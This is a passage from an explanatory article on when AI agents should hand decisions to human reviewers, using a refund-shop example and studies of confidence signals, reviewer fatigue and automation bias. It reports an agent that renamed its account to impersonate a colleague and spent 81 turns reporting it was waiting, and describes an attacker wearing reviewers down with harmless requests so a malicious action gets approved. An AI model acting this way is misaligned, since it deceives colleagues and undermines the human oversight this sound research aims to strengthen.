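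The gain from review therefore depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate successes from failures. The table shows how much the shop would gain by reviewing the 250 refunds with the lowest scores, if the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Discrimination | Failures among the 250 flagged | Daily saving after paying for reviews |
|---|---|---|
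| 0.50 (guessing) | 2 or 3 | −$600 |
| 0.60 | 5 | −$200 |
| 0.68 | 8 | $280 |
| 0.85 | 21 | $2,360 |
| 0.92 | 30 | $3,800 |

To find 60% of the failures in 5% of the requests, the shop needs a discrimination of about 0.92, higher than most of the measured results below.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how much this can matter in practice. Their method, READY, finds the least human review that an agent needs to meet a reliability target. They tested it on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and the method sent every answer below a cutoff to a reviewer. The researchers chose the cutoffs on half of the cases and tested them on the other half, using

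reliability = share kept × success rate on those + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. Discrimination was 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Sonnet 5. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and discrimination were essentially unrelated.

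The exact review percentages are less reliable than the general finding. Both systems overshot the target, reaching 85.6% and 82.8%. This happened partly because the researchers built in a safety margin and partly because agents state only a few confidence levels, which limits the available cutoffs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and could qualify only by sending every case to review.

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases either. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, so no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. Similarly, if the refund shop's clerks get 98% of refunds right, handing them every refund would double the failure rate from 1% to 2%.

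### Asking the agent how sure it is

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, but its quality varies widely. In the clinical audits, its discrimination ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 0.85 for five models on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. This difference may be because a search agent can check a candidate answer against each clue in the question, while a clinical audit depends more on judgement. Handling a refund requires both checking and judgement.

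The 0.85 applies only to confidence stated at the end of a run. Halfway through, none of the signals that Li and colleagues tested averaged more than 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, which made their earlier confidence irrelevant. On one benchmark, 87% of runs included at least one switch. The refund agent should therefore state its confidence between steps 9 and 10, after it works out the refund but before it pays it.

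Other results give less reason to rely on stated confidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Training can help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the final outcome. The model's discrimination, or how well its confidence separated successes from failures, rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. But in two of them, a predictor that used only the step number and output length did at least as well. The training mostly taught the model to predict which tasks it would fail, rather than which of its attempts at a given task would succeed.

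The shop should also let its own software apply the threshold instead of asking the agent whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%. Some other models escalated most cases even when it was above 90%. Size and model family did not explain the differences.

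Telling a model how much worse an error is than an escalation helped most when the model also reasoned more. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 64.7% of the time at first. That rose to 87.1% when researchers told it that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and increased its reasoning effort.

### Running the task several times

If five runs of the same request produce five different refund amounts, at least four are wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) used such disagreement to predict wrong answers on 100 questions. Disagreement worked better than stated confidence for all three models compared, but its discrimination for Claude was only about 0.65. Li and colleagues mostly found that stated confidence worked better. On one set of web searches, it scored 0.92 for GLM-4.7, while the best measure of disagreement across eight runs scored 0.84.

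*GraphACM* (2026) compares runs by their actions as well as their answers. Its measure averaged 0.81, compared with 0.77 for stated confidence and 0.73 for the best older measure of consistency. The paper counted a task as a success if at least half of ten runs succeeded, so these scores reflect how well each measure identifies hard tasks, not how well it predicts which run will fail.

These studies used different models, tasks and ways of asking for confidence, so the shop would have to compare the two signals on its own past requests. Measuring disagreement across five runs takes about five times as much computing as a single run, and four of the runs must stop before the payment. Like voting, it misses errors that the agent repeats across runs.

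### Training a separate predictor

A separate program can combine several signals to predict when an agent is wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to do this for an AI content moderator. The model used the probabilities the moderator gave to each possible answer, the moderator's stated confidence, and flags for missing evidence or unclear policy.

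In the best case, with GPT-4o-mini on written posts, the predictor cut total cost from $132 under the best simple rule to $38, and escalations from 331 to 148. Never escalating would have cost $127, less than the simple rule. Results on videos were mixed, and for some models the predictor saved nothing. The moderators were older models, and a review cost 64% as much as an error, far more than the 2% in the refund example.

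High scores for such predictors can also be misleading. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate scores 0.90 for distinguishing failed runs from successful ones across all 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.50, because it gives every run of that task the same number.

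The same problem affects whole benchmarks, where nearly all comparisons are between different tasks. When the researchers compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early warning systems scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93.

This is a serious problem for a system meant to interrupt an agent midway, but less so for the refund shop, which runs each request once and mainly needs to know which requests are hard. In one collection of tasks, a predictor given only each task's subject and difficulty rating scored 0.83. The shop has no such ratings, but it can use the past failure rate for each kind of request. In the earlier example, unusual requests made up 5% of traffic and the agent failed on 16% of them. A filter that flagged three-quarters of the unusual requests, and about 60 routine ones by mistake, would flag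 250 requests containing 30 failures, as in the selective automation example.

A predictor needs known failures to learn from. With 24 caught failures a day, the shop would soon have hundreds, but all of them would come from requests it already flags. The shop also needs to check a random sample of the requests it doesn't flag, or the predictor will never learn about the failures it misses.

### Fixed triggers

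An agent should hand some requests to a person regardless of its confidence. For large sums, the escalation rule gives a limit. At a 1% failure rate, a $4 review is worthwhile if a failure would cost more than 4 / (0.8 × 0.01), or $500. The same reasoning applies to actions that nobody can undo, because failures in those actions cost more.

Missing information is another good reason to ask a person, often the customer. Bachar and colleagues separate missing evidence from gaps in the policy, and the shop could do the same. If a photograph doesn't show the cracked jar, the agent should ask the customer for another. If the policy doesn't cover gifts returned by someone other than the buyer, the agent should ask whoever maintains the policy, whose answer can also settle later requests.

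Fixed triggers are easy to test and don't depend on the agent recognizing its own mistakes, but they miss failures nobody anticipated. The refund for the wrong blender was small and the request seemed complete, so neither trigger would have caught it. A rule that flagged customers with two orders for the same product would have caught it, but only if someone had thought to add that rule beforehand.

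Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that companies use fixed triggers of this kind, including mandatory human approval at critical steps in agents that serve outside customers. The researchers don't report how many failures these approvals prevent.

### What companies do now

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in live or pilot use. Among those who answered the question, 68% said their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. A refund agent that completes 12 steps alone therefore runs longer without a person than most of these agents. Some teams had an AI judge score each answer, sent the low-scoring ones to experts, and also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The respondents came largely from the researchers'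 professional networks, and agents have improved since, so current figures may differ.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, covers how often its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude sorted the reasons, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

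| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

At most of these stops, the agent asked for a decision or for information, and at only about one in nine did it ask for approval. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so how often it asks is a poor measure of how many failures its questions prevent.

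Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seemed to be watching the work and stepping in when necessary, which a person can't do for 5,000 refunds a day.

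Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, though that is probably an overestimate. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so every completed refund includes at least one irreversible action.

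### What a handover should contain

A person who receives an escalated task needs to know what has already happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended with the task undone and the account still renamed. A list of the agent's actions would have revealed the renamed account, and a deadline would have ended the wait.

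Suppose the shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. A courier left a $90 blender with a neighbour on March 1, the customer collected it on March 4, and the refund request arrived on April 2. The agent's handover could read:

- State reached: the writer is the account holder, the photograph shows a cracked jar, and the full refund would be $90.
- Actions already taken: none that changed a record. The agent has sent no payment and no message.
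- Open question: does the 30-day limit run from March 1 or March 4? The customer qualifies only if it runs from March 4.
- Deadline: noon on April 3, because the shop promises a reply within a day.
- If nobody answers: the case goes to the shift supervisor, the agent pays nothing, and the customer receives a new date for a reply.

After a payment timeout, the list of actions would also have to include the payment request and its key.

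The shop should choose carefully what happens to cases that nobody answers. If the system paid them automatically, the riskiest refunds of the day would go out unreviewed on a busy afternoon. If it refused them automatically, customers with valid claims would lose their money because the staff were busy. Passing the case to a second person avoids both problems, as long as that person has time to deal with it.

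## How much can human reviewers catch?

So far, we have assumed that the refund shop's reviewers catch 80% of the failures they receive. In practice, that share depends on how many cases reviewers get, how long they have for each one and how often a case turns out to be wrong.

### Four reviewers and 250 cases a day

The shop escalates 250 requests a day, and each takes a person about six minutes, which adds up to 25 hours of work. Four reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 32 hours between them, so they are busy 78% of the time. The spare 22% keeps the queue short. Cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so they pile up now and then even when the reviewers can keep up on average.

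The simplest queue formula covers one reviewer with a separate queue, and assumes that arrival times and review times vary at random. If a review takes s minutes on average and the reviewer is busy for a share u of the time,

average wait = s × u / (1 − u).

The last column of the table uses a longer formula for four reviewers who share one queue.

| Escalations a day | Reviewers busy | Average wait, separate queues | Average wait, one shared queue |
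|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 78% | 21 min | 4 min |
| 288 | 90% | 54 min | 12 min |
| 304 | 95% | 1 h 54 min | 27 min |
| 312 | 97.5% | 3 h 54 min | 57 min |

A 25% rise in escalations makes the wait more than ten times as long. At 320 escalations a day, the reviewers have no spare capacity and the queue keeps growing.

Failures also tend to cluster. If a fault causes five times the usual escalations in one day, the reviewers face 125 hours of work. They finish 320 cases and start the next morning with 930 waiting. On a normal day they can clear only 70 more cases than arrive, so they need about 13 days to catch up. To finish the same day, they would have to spend about 90 seconds on each case, enough to read the agent's summary but not to repeat its search for the order.

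*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence that when a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

### Looking for errors that are rarely there

Even reviewers with enough time can miss errors. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic paper on people who oversee automated factories and aircraft, explains why. Automation takes away the routine work and leaves people to watch for failures, which they do badly. The paper cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching something for more than about half an hour if very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also lose the skills they need to take over, because they no longer practise them. And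 if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person has little basis for judging which of its decisions to accept.

A refund reviewer is better placed to catch errors than someone watching a dial, because each case requires a decision and the records contain the right answer. But most cases are correct, and psychologists have found that people often miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

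Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. As targets became rarer, people became much more willing to answer "absent", although their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport security officers showed the same shift as novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention for most of the misses.

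The shop can't assume its reviewers would miss errors at these rates, because finding a wrong order in a database is different from finding a weapon in an X-ray image. But the pattern gives it another reason to choose its escalations well. Of all 5,000 requests, 1% are wrong, compared with 12% of the 250 flagged ones, so a good filter saves time and gives reviewers more reason to stay alert.

### Following the agent's suggestion

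People also tend to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, which is known as *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

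Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the rarity of errors can't explain this result. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a similar result for a simpler task, judging whether images had more dark or light cells. On the images where a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people who received the advice were wrong 32–35% of the time, compared with 4% for people who didn't.

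The shop could hide the agent's proposed refund until the reviewer has chosen which order to refund and worked out the amount. This would make each review slower, but a reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may approve it just because it looks right.

### What a high approval rate shows

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of care that comes from answering many similar requests. Coding agents provide the best evidence because many ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* confirms the widely quoted figure that users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97%.

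Neither figure proves that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. An approval rate can show carelessness only if we know how many requests should have been rejected. In the refund shop's queue, about 30 of the 250 flagged refunds are wrong. Reviewers who approved 97% of the 250 would reject only seven or eight, so at least 22 wrong refunds would get through.

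Anthropic also tested this directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but the fall during the session is still good evidence of fatigue.

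Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests when tired or short of time. A tool that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust may therefore grant an agent permissions the user never considered. Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

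### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each, a coding agent to write the code, and ample opportunity to check its work. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

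In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got toward fixing the defects.

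| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Almost all participants checked something, but many only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, the participant had the evidence on screen and misread it.

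Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results.

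A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

These were short tasks with planted defects, and some participants said the stakes felt low. But a third of the tasks had a hidden defect, compared with about one in eight of the shop's flagged refunds, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than the shop's reviewers do. The shop shouldn't treat its reviewers' confidence as evidence that they are catching errors.

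### A simulated reviewer who tires

If reviewers get worse as they handle more cases, sending them more can let more failures through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first C cases and then gradually tires:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (cases beyond C), with a minimum of 0.2.

Turan applied this to 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most of them risky or deliberately hard to judge. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The simulation sent every action that scored above a threshold to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions through without review but tires the reviewer.

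| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's study included no human reviewers. Turan chose the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. Anthropic's test supports the idea that reviewers get worse as they tire, but its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even when fresh, far below the perfect detection that Turan assumes at the start.

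Suppose the refund shop applies this model to four such reviewers, each of whom tires after 50 cases, with failures scattered randomly through the queue. If the shop flags 250 requests, the reviewers catch about 29 of the 30 failures among them. If it flags 500, they catch only about 23 of 36, and if it flags 1,000, they catch 18 of 42.

This decline depends on the order of the cases. If 500 cases were flagged and the reviewers handled the riskiest 250 first, they would catch about 31 failures, slightly more than before, because the extra cases would tire them only after they had reviewed the important ones. The shop can sort its queue this way every morning, but a coding agent that waits for each approval can't reorder its requests.

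Sorting would also help against an attacker who sends many harmless requests to wear reviewers down. In Turan's simulation, a cautious system escalated 88% of routine actions, and a malicious action sent after 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval. With a system that escalated 26% of routine actions, that chance stayed at zero until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions.

### What helps overloaded reviewers

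Asking people less often has the clearest support. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what commands can reach, cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. The sandbox protects users only if someone sets it up correctly. People can also approve a whole plan instead of every step. Anthropic's automatic check can replace many approvals too, but in an earlier evaluation it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. In the refund shop, payment software could take over any review that only compares the refund with the original payment. If that removed 50 cases a day, the reviewers would be busy 63% of the time instead of 78%.

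The shop can also plant test errors in the queue. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, they didn't help students find a type of target that the researchers never planted. The shop would therefore need to plant wrong orders, dates and amounts, and block payment on all of them.

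Planted errors may make people more suspicious without making them better at telling errors from correct work. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared one searcher who saw many planted targets with two searchers who saw none, at the same total workload. In a test with simulated tumours, the planted targets led to more correct detections but also more false alarms. The shop may accept more false alarms if each causes only a short delay. Fifty planted cases a day would raise the reviewers' load to 94%, and with separate queues the average wait would grow from 21 minutes to 90. Twenty-five a day would keep the wait under 40 minutes and still show, within a month, roughly what share of errors the reviewers catch.

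Feedback also needs care. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more inclined to answer "absent" when they were told the result of every case, probably because nearly every result confirmed that nothing was wrong. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the planted cases.

Reviewing similar cases together saves time because the reviewer reads the relevant rule only once. If 100 of the 250 escalations concern returned gifts and batching cuts each of those reviews from six minutes to three, the shop saves five hours a day. Batching may also make an odd case easier to spot. But a reviewer who misreads the rule will get the whole batch wrong, so somebody else should check a few cases from each batch before the shop pays.

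The shop can learn what its filter misses by randomly auditing unflagged requests, but these audits prevent few failures. Only 0.42% of unflagged requests are wrong, so auditors are likely to overlook some errors. The shop should correct for this by planting errors among the requests they audit.

A second reviewer for severe cases can miss the same errors as the first, just as two models can. Wolfe and colleagues found that when one searcher missed a rare target, the other usually did too, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double checking as inconclusive. The shop should reserve second reviews for a few expensive refunds and not show the second reviewer the first one's answer. Checking ten refunds a day a second time would take only an extra hour.

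Finally, the shop can slow the agent down. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them in a way and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. The shop could stop the agent from taking new requests when 320 cases, a full day's work, are waiting for review. Customers would still wait on the day of the fault, but nobody would have to rush through reviews. Once staff fixed the fault, the agent could handle most of the waiting requests without help.

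### Limiting the output instead

Naito thinks that better review only buys time and that institutions must limit the flow of AI output itself. Let V be the number of outputs to review, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' available time. Review is real only while

V × L ≤ C.

Beyond that point, oversight exists in name only, because people approve work they haven't properly examined. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), also describes how systems of agents can fail when oversight becomes overloaded before people can intervene.

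Hiring helps less than it seems to, because the number of reviewers usually grows by a fixed amount each year while AI output can grow by a percentage. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers covers only 2.6 years of growth. At that rate, the refund shop's four reviewers, who can handle 320 cases and now get 250, would reach their limit in about 11 months. Naito proposes capping the total amount of work admitted for review and estimating that amount from features software can count, such as the number of pages and claims in a patent application.

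Naito argues that even if AI did the checking, somebody would have to check the AI checker, because a person remains accountable for the result. Naito also disagrees that nominal review is acceptable if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, because the number of failures matters when mistakes do severe harm, and that number can rise even while the failure rate falls.

The proposal is theoretical, and Naito has not fitted it to data. It is meant for fields such as patents and court filings, where mistakes can do serious harm, no program can verify the answer, and anyone can submit as much as they like. Refunds differ because code can check many of them and the shop decides how many to escalate. If requests grew by 30%, the shop could keep escalating only the riskiest 250. But on the figures used so far, failures that no reviewer sees would rise from 20 a day to about 30, the kind of growth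 that worries Naito.

For its four reviewers to examine every refund properly, the shop would have to cap the agent at 320 refunds a day, about 6% of its requests. A cap makes no sense for a $20 refund, because a mistake costs little and the customer would wait for weeks. It is much more reasonable for rare actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a customer's full order history to a new email address. Four reviewers can examine all of these if the agent proposes ten a day, but most should wait if it proposes 500.
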